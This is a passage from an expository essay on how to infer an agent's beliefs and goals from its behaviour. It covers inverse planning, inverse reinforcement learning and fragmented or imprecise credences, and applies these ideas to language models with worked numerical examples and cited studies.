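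*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) measured how often a model's action was the best response to its own stated belief, in situations where its action depended on the state of the game. Agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for a Qwen model, 17 points above for a Mistral model and 4 points below for an OLMo model. But the prompt for beliefs specified an opponent with no weaknesses to exploit, while the prompt for actions didn't describe the opponent. When an action didn't match the stated belief, the model may have assumed different opponents for the two prompts, or it may have held the belief and planned badly.

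## Inferring beliefs and goals together from sequences of actions

When an agent acts against its stated belief, a series of its actions can help show whether it planned badly or never held the belief. To use this evidence, an observer assumes a planner, a procedure that turns beliefs and goals into actions, and works out how likely it was to produce the observed actions under each combination of belief and goal. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) named this approach inverse planning because it runs a model of planning backwards.

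### The calculation

Let b be the agent's initial belief and g its goal. The observer gives each pair a prior probability P(b, g), then updates it on the actions a_1 to a_T. In essentially the form that *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses, the updated probability is

P(b, g | a_1, …, a_T) ∝ P(b, g) × P(a_1 | b_1, g) × … × P(a_T | b_T, g).

Here b_t is what an agent that began with b would believe when it chose action t, given everything it had seen by then. The sign ∝ means the observer divides each product by the sum of the products for all pairs, so that the results add up to 1.

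Agents don't always take the best action, so the observer usually assumes a noisy-choice rule:

P(a | b_t, g) = e^(β EU(a)) / Σ e^(β EU(a′)),

where EU(a) is the action's expected utility for an agent with that belief and goal, and the sum covers every available action. An agent with a high β nearly always takes the best action, and one with a β of 0 picks at random. This is the temperature formula again, with β in place of 1/T.

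Suppose an agent knows that one of two closed boxes holds a key. It has to open one box and doesn't expect a second turn. It opens the left box. The agent may want the key and think the key is on the left, or want to avoid the key and think the key is on the right.

Suppose finding the key is worth 1 to an agent that wants it and −1 to an agent that wants to avoid it, and an empty box is worth 0. An agent that thinks the key is on one side has a credence of 0.9 that it is there. For the agent that wants the key and thinks it is on the left, the left box is worth 0.9 and the right box 0.1. For the agent that wants to avoid the key and thinks it is on the right, the left box is worth −0.1 and the right box −0.9. The left box is better by 0.8 in both cases, so with β = 2.5 both agents open it 88% of the time, and we can't tell them apart from this choice.

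Now suppose the left box is empty. The agent can either open the right box or leave, and leaving is worth 0. It opens the right box. Any agent now knows where the key is, so one that wants the key opens the right box 92% of the time, and one that wants to avoid the key opens it 8% of the time. The observer started with a probability of 0.25 for each pair of belief and goal.

| Goal | Initial belief | Probability of opening left | After opening left | After then opening right |
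|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the key | Key on the left | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Get the key | Key on the right | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Avoid the key | Key on the left | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Avoid the key | Key on the right | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

The agent's initial belief did not influence its last action, since by then it knew where the key was. Even so, the probability that the agent initially thought the key was on the left rises from 0.50 to 0.82 once we observe that action. This is because the last action reveals the agent's goal, and knowing the goal makes the earlier action evidence about the initial belief.

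The inference also depends on the options the agent passed up. If the agent could have left at the start without opening anything, the agent that wants the key would still have opened the left box 81% of the time, but the agent that wants to avoid the key would have opened it only 41% of the time. The observer therefore needs to know which options the agent thought it had.

### Comparisons with human judgment

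Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason about goals in this way. They showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze toward one of three marked places, and told them the dot was an intelligent alien. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. When the alien walked around a wall that had a gap, participants rated a place as a less likely goal if the alien could have reached it faster through the gap.

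A second group rated what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point on the path. A third group watched complete paths and predicted which route the alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlations between the participants' answers and the answers calculated under different assumptions about goals.

| Assumption | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
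| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There can be a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest movement counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule that used only the latest movement did nearly as well as the best planner at judging the current goal, because most paths led fairly directly to one place. No single assumption did best on all three tasks, so an observer has to decide in advance what kinds of goals to consider. A goal with enough intermediate stops can fit any path perfectly. Bayesian updating counters this by giving each of the many possible complicated goals a lower prior probability, so a detour has to be long or repeated before a hidden stop becomes the better explanation.

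The alien in these experiments was assumed to know the whole maze, so only its goals were inferred. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the inference to beliefs. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. A second parking space is out of sight behind a building, and may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was there, although no Mexican truck ever appeared.

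The calculation gives the same result. Each step slightly reduces the student's utility, so he must have had a reason to walk on. His turning back shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, so he was probably hoping to find the Mexican truck. But this doesn't reveal exactly how confident he was. Roughly, the walk is worthwhile if his credence that the Mexican truck is there, multiplied by how much he prefers it to the Korean one, exceeds the utility he loses by walking. If he loses 1 unit, a credence of 0.5 and a preference of 3 units would justify the walk, and so would a credence of 0.1 and a preference of 15 units. As with the refused bet, one choice constrains only a combination of belief and desire, so the observer needs a prior to estimate each separately.

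Across 73 such scenarios, the calculated desires correlated with participants' ratings at 0.91 and the calculated beliefs at 0.78. When Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues assumed that the student already knew where every truck was, the correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and about 0 for beliefs. Assuming that walking took no effort had a similar effect. However, a simple formula based on the direction of movement, with weights fitted to the participants' answers, matched their belief ratings almost as well as the full calculation (0.77), though it did worse on desires (0.62).

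In a second experiment, participants couldn't see the food carts and had to work out where each one was from the path of someone who could. The full calculation correlated with their answers at 0.91, and the simple formula at 0.61. This is better evidence that people use something like a theory of planning, because the formula did worse even with 48 adjustable weights.

Neither set of experiments tested whether inverse planning finds an agent's real beliefs, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had none. The high correlations show that the method agrees with human interpreters. That agreement matters to an interpretationist, but it won't persuade someone who thinks people might misread an unfamiliar kind of agent.

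### Taking beliefs as known

Inverse reinforcement learning is a closely related method from computer science. It infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action according to how good it is for the agent. Its standard form assumes that the agent knows its situation and how its actions change that situation, so the observer only has to infer the rewards. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) notes that even this problem has no unique solution, because many reward functions explain the same behavior. For instance, a reward of 0 everywhere makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any behavior.

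If the agent is mistaken about its situation, the method attributes the mistake to its goals. Suppose the observer of the two boxes can see that the key is on the right and assumes that the agent knows this. When the agent opens the left box, the observer assigns a probability of 0.92 to its wanting to avoid the key. When it then opens the right box, the evidence from the two actions cancels out, and the probability falls to 0.50. An observer who allowed for a false belief would by then assign a probability of 0.92 to the agent's wanting the key.

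### Goals and planning errors

All of these calculations assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. In its setup, the observer already knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation, so no further observation could help. The observer has to explain the policy as the result of a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into that policy. The planner covers everything between the rewards and the behavior, including any false beliefs.

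Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce the same policy. The behavior therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

A natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Any pair that produces the policy also describes the policy, since we can get the policy by running the planner on the rewards. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But these three pairs add almost nothing to it:

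- a planner that always follows the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, but we learn nothing useful from them about what the agent wants. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. An agent that competently pursues R behaves exactly like an agent that has the goal −R and always works against it, and describing the second agent takes only two extra minus signs.

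The remaining step is the claim that the explanation we would accept is more complicated than the three useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. A realistic account of a person has to say how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so an account of someone's errors contains information that their behavior doesn't. The claim also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, since someone could design a language that gives the right explanation a very short name, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would.

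This ambiguity goes further than the one in decision theory, where different credences and utilities can fit the same preferences but the agent is always assumed to choose well by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and can't learn them from behavior alone. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong.

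Lewis's principles of rationalization and charity are assumptions of this kind. An interpretationist can also say that working reliably toward an outcome is part of what wanting it means, so no agent can perfectly defeat its own goals. This rules out the reversed agent, but it doesn't settle more ordinary cases, such as whether someone who keeps smoking wants to smoke or wants to stop and keeps failing.

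### Better planners and more evidence

The noisy-choice rule is an assumption about the planner. It excludes the reversed agent, because a positive β makes better actions more likely. But it handles habits badly, because it treats mistakes as independent random errors. Suppose an agent wants the key but always opens the left box out of habit, even when the key is in plain view on the right. With β = 2.5, each such choice multiplies the observer's odds that the agent wants to avoid the key by about 12. After three choices, the odds have grown by a factor of about 1,800, and the observer is almost certain, wrongly, that the agent wants to avoid the key.

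In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead limit the agent's planning. The agent searches for a route up to a randomly chosen limit, follows the best partial plan it has found, and then plans again. It can therefore make a move that looks sensible but leaves it unable to reach its goal. In one maze, an agent uses its only key on the door nearest a blue gem, without noticing that it needed two other keys first. The inference program still identifies the blue gem as the agent's goal.

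In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, the program's probabilities for each goal correlated with the participants' at 0.89. Inverse reinforcement learning with noisy choices reached 0.51. Some of its errors came when an agent turned back. Random noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its last step for no reason, so the method treated turning back as weak evidence about the goal.

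This planner is more realistic, but agents may plan differently. In a task where agents stacked blocks to spell words, the program had identified the right word 87% of the time by three quarters of the way through if the agents searched in the way it assumed, but 43% of the time if they used a cruder way of judging their progress. The program also chose from a list of at most 20 goals and didn't infer beliefs. If an agent headed for the wrong door because it thought the gem was there, the program would attribute this to poor planning or a different goal.

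The observer can also get more evidence by changing the environment. In the two-box example, the observer could first make the boxes transparent. The agent then knows where the key is, so its choice shows whether it wants the key. The observer could then use opaque boxes to find out what the agent believes. Ramsey's method also measures desires before beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that experiments like this can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, plans perfectly and behaves consistently in new environments, and if the observer can design those environments. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions. Varying the environment also doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the reversed agent would behave like the original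 in every environment.

An agent that can speak could tell us what it is looking for. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot infers what a person is trying to build from both the person's messages and their moves. Speech would settle the two-box case if the agent were sincere and we understood it, but understanding it raises Davidson's problem again, because we need to know what the words mean to the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values change with details such as the order of the questions, so we can't just let the agent decide which of its actions were mistakes.

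### Language models as the agents under study

Many recent papers combine language models with inverse planning, and most use the language model as the observer. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model suggests what someone choosing a restaurant might want and estimates how likely each move would be given each desire. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of which beliefs and goals to consider, and *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model's probabilities in place of the planner's. This work tests how well language models interpret others, so it provides no direct evidence of what the models themselves believe.

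Other researchers do interpret the behavior of language models, but infer only rewards. *IR³* (2026) compares a model before and after training on human feedback. It trains a separate network to distinguish the trained model's response from several of the original model's responses, and treats the network's scores as the reward that would explain the change. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over a model's possible objectives, which shows how much uncertainty remains given the data. Neither method accounts for false beliefs, so a model that gave a harmful answer because it was misinformed could appear to value harm.

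Few studies infer both the beliefs and the goals of a language-model agent. The closest is *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which infers only the goals from actions. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, move through a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They applied inverse reinforcement learning, one step at a time, to 3,194 of its moves to infer how much it valued each position. To infer its beliefs, they trained probes on its internal activity to predict its position and whether it had the key.

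They then calculated how much value each move gave up compared with the best move according to the model's apparent beliefs and values. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first, so its moves fitted its apparent beliefs better after reasoning. But those beliefs were also harder to read after reasoning, when the probes found the model's exact position 13% of the time instead of 35%.

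The inferred values are a weak point because they predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Much of the measured loss may therefore come from wrong values rather than a failure to act on beliefs. Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The model had therefore noticed the wall, but it reported this in a separate query, so it may not have used that information when it moved.

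Arghal and colleagues studied the same model and found a real counterpart to the two boxes. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It may value keys, believe that it will need one, or have a habit of collecting things that usually matter in such games. Its path alone isn't enough to tell which. A researcher could try to separate these explanations by first stating in the prompt that there are no doors, then making the route with the key longer. A mistaken belief should disappear after the first change. A liking for keys should survive that change but stop affecting the route once the detour is long enough. A habit might follow the same pattern, so the tests might not distinguish it from a liking, which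 is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem on a small scale.

Researchers can return a language-model agent to the same situation and let it choose again, so they can estimate the probability of each action directly. Arghal and colleagues counted moves over repeated runs instead of using token probabilities, which are close to 1 after the model has reasoned. Repetition gives a better estimate of β, but it wouldn't distinguish the two agents that both open the left box 88% of the time.

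Both grid studies let the model see the entire grid at every step. Arghal and colleagues chose this partly because language-model agents, including leading ones, did badly when part of the grid was hidden, for example by retracing their steps unnecessarily. This made it hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of purpose. But an agent that can see everything has little room for false beliefs, so these experiments have no equivalent of the student's walk around the building. To infer a model's beliefs from its path, researchers would have to hide something from it and then use a planner that makes the same kinds of mistakes as the model.

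## Credences that change with the prompt

The methods described so far combine answers to different prompts as though one agent had given them all. Smolin and Wilder, for example, use three answers about a patient to predict 13 decisions. This is risky because a language model's answers often differ between prompts. Suppose that a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 in one conversation and "no rain" a probability of 0.6 in another. It may have a single, incoherent set of credences. It may have two coherent sets, one with rain at 0.6 and the other with rain at 0.4, and each prompt may elicit a different one. Or it may have no credence in rain, and the wording of each prompt may produce the number. A trader would make the same profit in any of these cases, so we can't use a Dutch book to determine which description is right.

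### Beliefs in fragments

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis used one of his own mistakes to explain how a person can have inconsistent beliefs. He had believed that a street ran east–west, that a nearby railroad ran north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In classical logic, inconsistent premises imply every sentence, but Lewis didn't believe everything. He explained this by saying that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment included the street's direction, another included the railroad's, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so he never believed their conjunction. Once he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

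Robert Stalnaker argued in 1984 that someone with fragmented beliefs can still act rationally. Each action may follow from a coherent view of the world, even if no single view guides them all.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe such a person with a table. Each row lists a situation in which the person has to choose or answer, and the information available to them in it. One of their examples is a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups but confidently helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. To predict what she will do, we have to say which belief she acts on in each task. We can't just call her unsure about the beard, because an unsure witness would hesitate. We also can't just say she believes both that the man had a beard and that he didn't, because that would be equally true of a witness who picked beardless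 men from lineups and described a bearded one to the artist.

What people say can also differ from what they do. Cyclists typically start a right turn by steering left, but most of them will say they steer right. A model could similarly have access to one credence when it states a probability and another when it bets.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) put a probability function in each row of the table. Every function is coherent, but functions in different rows can disagree. In situation c, the agent should choose the option with the greatest expected utility according to P_c, the probability function in row c. If there is only one row, this is the standard rule.

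Elga and Rayo also allow each row to have its own utilities, which brings back the problem of the refused bet. Suppose a model acts on a 40% chance of kidney disease when the prompt is about screening a patient, but not when it is offered an equivalent bet. The model may have different credences in the two situations, or it may have the same credence and different utilities. Smolin and Wilder in effect assume the same credence, because they fit one latent belief to each case and let the tipping point vary with the prompt.

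### Prompts that add evidence

For a language model, we can treat each prompt as a situation. Let P_c(A) be the model's credence in A when its prompt is c. This credence should change when the prompt contains new evidence. A model with a single set of credences P should have

P_c(A) = P(A | E_c),

where E_c is the evidence in prompt c. If one prompt includes a forecast of rain and another doesn't, the model should give rain a higher probability in the first. Its credences are fragmented if its probabilities differ even though both prompts contain the same evidence.

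The evidence a prompt contains isn't always obvious. A note about the user's phone battery has no bearing on a stock's return, although notes like this made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent. But the question "Why did the trial fail?" suggests that the trial failed, and even a neutral question may reveal something about the person asking it. A researcher could reduce this ambiguity by tossing a coin to choose between two wordings and telling the model how the wording was chosen. The choice would then carry no information about the trial, and a model with a single set of credences should give the same answer to both wordings.

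Some prompts add no evidence but help an agent use what it already knows. Elga and Rayo ask their readers for an English word that ends in "mt". People who know how to spell "dreamt" may still fail to think of it. Similarly, a prompt that asks a model to go through a patient's risk factors may change its answer for a good reason. The new answer is then better evidence of what the model can work out, but we should still use the old one to predict what the model will do without such a prompt.

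### Whether fragments explain anything

We can fit any behavior if we give every prompt its own set of credences. If the model answers 0.6 to one prompt and 0.4 to the next, we record 0.6 and 0.4, and no answer could prove us wrong.

Norby's *Against fragmentation* makes a similar objection to fragments in human minds. Calling a fragment active just means that it guides what the person does. So saying that people act on a belief when its fragment is active means only that they act on it when they act on it. Psychologists can find out what triggers a belief. For example, the letters "Sal" may help someone remember that the capital of Oregon is Salem. But Norby thinks that once we know the triggers, we can predict behavior from them and no longer need the fragments.

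Elga and Rayo agree that a table with too many rows is only a list of behavior. They want rows fine enough to capture most of what the agent does, but coarse enough to give a systematic description. We can test a language model's table by using it to predict answers that we didn't use to build it. A table with a separate row for every prompt can't predict answers to a new prompt, and it would need 8,000 numbers to describe a model's answers about 500 patients on 16 prompts. Smolin and Wilder need one number for each patient and a few dozen others. For the strongest models, they could predict responses to a way of presenting the decision that they had left out.

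This also answers part of Norby's objection. Suppose that formal prompts call up one set of credences and casual prompts another. We can't predict an answer from the prompt's formality alone, because we also need to know the probabilities in each set. Since each set is coherent, a few of its probabilities determine others. If the formal set gives rain a probability of 0.6, and late trams a probability of 0.5 if it rains, we can predict that the model will give rain and late trams together a probability of 0.3 when the prompt is formal.

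Norby also argues that fragments make it too easy for a state to count as a belief. If someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat, you may go along with the description for a few minutes without believing it, because you know that the tooth isn't gold. Similarly, a language model that gives a flat Earth a high probability only after a prompt tells it to speak as a flat-earther is probably pretending. We have better reason to call a set of credences a fragment of belief if it guides many different tasks without any instruction to pretend.

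### Two authors with different styles

Even perfect training can make a model's probabilities depend on wording. Dragonevskiy imagines a corpus by two authors who disagree about a claim and tend to write in different styles. Suppose each author has written 50 documents about whether a certain painting is a forgery.

| | Formal documents | Casual documents |
|---|---|---|
| Author who calls it a forgery | 40 | 10 |
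| Author who calls it genuine | 10 | 40 |
| Share that call it a forgery | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A model that predicts this corpus perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal document and 0.2 in a casual one. More generally, if each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + r)/2, Bayes' rule gives the claim a probability of (1 + r)/2 in the formal style and (1 − r)/2 in the casual one. In the table, r is 0.6.

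The model's probabilities are coherent within each style. But a trader can buy a ticket on forgery for 0.2 in a casual conversation, sell one for 0.8 in a formal conversation, and earn 0.6 whether or not the painting is a forgery. If the tickets can add up to no more than 1, as in the earlier measure of incoherence, the trader buys half a ticket and sells half a ticket, and earns 0.3. Each answer is also 0.3 away from 0.5, the nearest single credence. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't close the gap, because 0.8 and 0.2 are the correct predictions. Dragonevskiy attributes the gap to the training objective, which never compares the probabilities a model gives to one claim in two contexts.

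One could object that the model is right to use the style, since it is evidence of who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this for text in the corpus, but replies that people who use the model choose a style or language freely, so their choice is no evidence about the painting. That seems right, but it also suggests that 0.8 was always the probability that the author of a formal document will call the painting a forgery, rather than a credence that it is one. Hofweber and colleagues, who deny that models with only pretraining have beliefs, could say that the example matters only if the gap survives later training.

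Assigning this model a separate set of probabilities for each style would let us predict new cases. If the same authors disagree about whether a letter is authentic, the model's probabilities that it is authentic will also differ by 0.6 between styles. Its probabilities for the letter's date won't differ if the authors agree about the date.

### The same claims in two formats

Dragonevskiy also asked four small chat models about the same claims in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The probabilities came from the first token of each answer. A trader who exploits a gap between the two formats' probabilities earns half of it, so the average gap is twice the average profit.

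| Model | Average profit | Average gap | Claims with a gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.151 | 0.30 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.021 | 0.04 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.064 | 0.13 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.070 | 0.14 | 7.5% |

The 7B model was nearly certain of most of its answers, so a large gap usually meant that it had switched from one answer to the opposite one. Complete reversals on 13% of claims would account for its whole average gap. It was also much less consistent on some subjects than others. In bets on negations and paraphrases, where a trader could earn at most 0.5, the median profit was 0 for capital cities and people's ages, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. The model may have stable credences about capitals but only guesses about rivers, which change with the wording.

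These figures warrant caution, partly because Dragonevskiy decided to compare the formats only after the planned measure had found little incoherence within a single format. The two formats differ in both language and question type, so we can't tell which caused the gap. Reading the first token is also error-prone. In one discarded run, a Cyrillic answer label had the same first token as the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers. These chat models also aren't perfect predictors of a corpus, so the results are consistent with the two-author example but don't test it.

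Training can narrow the gap. When Dragonevskiy trained the smallest model with a penalty for differences between formats, the average profit was 0.041, compared with 0.116 after ordinary training on facts and 0.137 after training that also rewarded accurate probabilities but had no penalty. Making the answers agree without training, by moving two conflicting answers to the nearest coherent pair, was less successful and reduced accuracy by about three percentage points.

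### Reasoning the model has already written

Even when the prompt stays the same, a model's answer can depend on the reasoning it happens to write first. Smolin and Wilder measured this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each of their three domains. For every case, they had each model reason five times about how likely the event was, without telling it to give a number. They then asked for a probability and sampled five separate answers from each piece of reasoning, for 25 answers per case. About half of the variance in a case's answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

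For example, suppose the answers about one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a variance of 100). About 50 of that variance would come from the reasoning, so a typical piece of reasoning would move the average answer up or down by about 7 points. The other 50 would remain among answers that followed exactly the same text. So even if we treat every word written so far as part of the prompt, we still need repeated answers to estimate P_c. The one-half figure is also only a share of the variance, and the variance itself may be small. If a model's answers about a patient are all between 20% and 22%, the source of the variation matters little.

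The reasoning contained no new facts about the patient. It may have helped the model use information it already had, as with "dreamt". But a model that has just described a patient as high-risk may also give a high number simply because it matches that description. A researcher could test for this by inserting a confident conclusion with no supporting reasons and checking whether the answer shifts as much as it did with the reasoning.

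Smolin and Wilder could use the model's responses after one piece of reasoning to predict its responses after another, though usually less accurately. This suggests that conversations with the same weights start from similar credences and then diverge.

### Whether the weights, the conversation or the persona has the credence

If a model gives different answers in two conversations, we have to decide whether one believer has changed its answer or two believers disagree. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He says this entity has "quasi-beliefs", which may or may not be real beliefs. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) reports that the other candidates Chalmers considers include the model itself and the hardware that runs it. Congdon thinks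 that looking for a physical location is ultimately futile.

Smolin and Wilder cite Chalmers, Goldstein and Lederman (2025), and Beckmann and Butlin (2026) for a wider set of candidates, which also includes the model while it has a particular persona. An observer must choose among them because the choice determines which answers can count as evidence about the same credence. The table applies the main candidates to the model that gives forgery a probability of 0.8 in a formal conversation and 0.2 in a casual one.

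| Believer | Answers the observer can combine | What the two probabilities would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All the model's answers | One believer has fragmented or incoherent credences |
| Conversation | Answers within one conversation | Two believers disagree |
| Persona | Answers in the same role, in any conversation | The model is unsure which persona is speaking |

If the credences belong to the conversation, its answers may agree only because the model's earlier answers are part of its input. Researchers can avoid this by copying the conversation and asking each copy a different question. Ramsey couldn't do this with people, whose opinions might change when he offered them a bet. But each copy is, strictly speaking, a new conversation, so researchers still have to assume that the question didn't change the credence.

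If the believer is a persona, 0.8 may not be anyone's credence. The first author is certain that the painting is a forgery and the second is certain that it is genuine, so 0.8 is only the probability that the first author is writing. If the conversation then provides a second, independent clue of the same strength that the first author is writing, the odds go from 4:1 to 16:1 and the probability of forgery rises to 0.94, although the model has learned nothing about the painting.

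To follow Andrews's advice and test coherence within one role, we need to know which conversations involve the same persona. If we sorted them by what the model said about the painting, the answers within each group would agree automatically, and Norby's objection would apply again. We would have to identify the persona some other way, such as by the instructions in the prompt.

Smolin and Wilder suggest comparing the candidates by how closely their answers agree. An interpretationist could then choose the believer whose answers best predict one another, and might choose differently for different claims. A model's credence about the capital of France probably varies little between conversations, so we can attribute it to the weights. Its credence that a player called Jamie is a werewolf depends on the transcript of one game and on what the model has written about that game, so it belongs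 more naturally to the conversation, which may contain only a few answers about Jamie.

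## Ranges of credence when choices are few or incomplete

If a conversation contains only a few answers about Jamie, an interpreter probably can't find a single number for the model's credence that Jamie is a werewolf, and may instead find a range, such as 0.6 to 0.8. The model may have an exact credence that its few choices don't reveal, or it may have no exact credence because it has no settled preference between some of the bets. More choices will keep narrowing the range if the credence is exact, but the narrowing will stop if the preferences are unsettled.

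The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces the distinction between imprecise credences and rough estimates of credences to Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley. An agent with unsettled preferences has an imprecise credence, which is a set or range of probabilities instead of a single number. If an interpreter has too little data, their estimate is rough even though the agent's credence may be exact.

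### Bounds from a few bets

Suppose the model values points at face value, and we trade tickets with it that are worth one point if Jamie is a werewolf. If it buys a ticket for 0.6 points, its credence that Jamie is a werewolf is at least 0.6, and if it sells one for 0.8, its credence is at most 0.8. Refusals are weaker evidence. If a model with an exact credence refuses to buy at 0.7, its credence is at most 0.7, but a model with unsettled preferences might refuse both to buy and to sell at that price.

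Now suppose the model also buys a ticket on another player, Sam, for 0.5 and sells one for 0.7. Let A be the proposition that Jamie is a werewolf and B the proposition that Sam is. We know P(A) is in [0.6, 0.8] and P(B) is in [0.5, 0.7], but not whether the model thinks the two are connected. Its credence that both players are werewolves could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, and the table shows one way to reach each limit.

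| | Both | Only Jamie | Only Sam | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest credence in both | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Highest credence in both | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The credence in both A and B must be at least 0.1, because P(A) and P(B) add up to at least 1.1 and the excess over 1 has to come from overlap. It can be at most 0.7, because it can't exceed P(B).

With more propositions, a linear program can find the range. The unknowns are the probabilities of the four cases, and each accepted price limits a sum of them. The program finds the lowest and highest value of any other bet. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, explains that the lower limit can also be understood through trades. The model will pay 1.1 in total for two tickets, one on each player. If it also has to hand back one point whatever happens, it ends up with 1 if both are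 werewolves, 0 if one is, and −1 if neither is. A single ticket that pays 1 only if both are werewolves is never worse than this package, so the model should pay at least 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 for it.

One more trade can tighten several limits at once. If the model buys a ticket on both being werewolves for 0.6, P(B) must also be at least 0.6, and the probability that at least one of them is a werewolf is at most 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.9. If it instead paid 0.5 for a ticket against Jamie, no probabilities would fit its trades, and by de Finetti's theorem we could make a Dutch book against it.

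These bounds all depend on knowing how much the model values the points. When we have to infer the utilities too, we may learn very little from a few choices. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) gives a short chain of preferences that fits any probability above 1/2 for the proposition being tested, and any utilities that rank one outcome above the other. The preferences in the chain are already consistent, so narrowing the range requires a richer set of options.

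### Sets of credences and utilities

Savage's theorem requires an agent to rank any two options, so it doesn't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. But we can consider every way of completing the agent's ranking. Each completed ranking that meets Savage's conditions gives a pair of a credence function and a utility function, and the set of all these pairs represents the agent's incomplete preferences. The agent prefers X to Y if X has the higher expected utility on every pair in the set. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a representation theorem of this kind in 1995, which *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) counts among the first. In Jeffrey's theory, even a complete ranking gives a set of pairs rather than a single pair.

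When we infer a range of credences and utilities, we have to keep each credence paired with the utilities that go with it. James Joyce, who defended sets of probability functions in 2010, compares such a set to a committee. Each member has exact opinions, and the agent holds only the opinions that all the members share. Suppose a doctor's opinions are represented by a committee of two. The first member has a credence of 0.2 that a patient is ill and thinks a missed case is six times as bad as a false alarm. The second has a credence of 0.5 and thinks a missed case is twice as bad. Both favor treatment, since 0.2 × 6 is greater than 0.8 and 0.5 × 2 is greater than 0.5. But if we combined the first member's credence with the second member's view of missed cases, the result would favor not treating, since 0.2 × 2 is less than 0.8, and we would wrongly conclude that the doctor was undecided.

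Incompleteness also makes it harder to separate belief from desire. According to *The shape of incomplete preferences*, if preferences are complete and prizes are worth the same in every state, only one pair of a probability distribution and a utility function fits the preferences. When preferences are incomplete, the same assumption about prizes does less to separate the two.

### The small-improvement test

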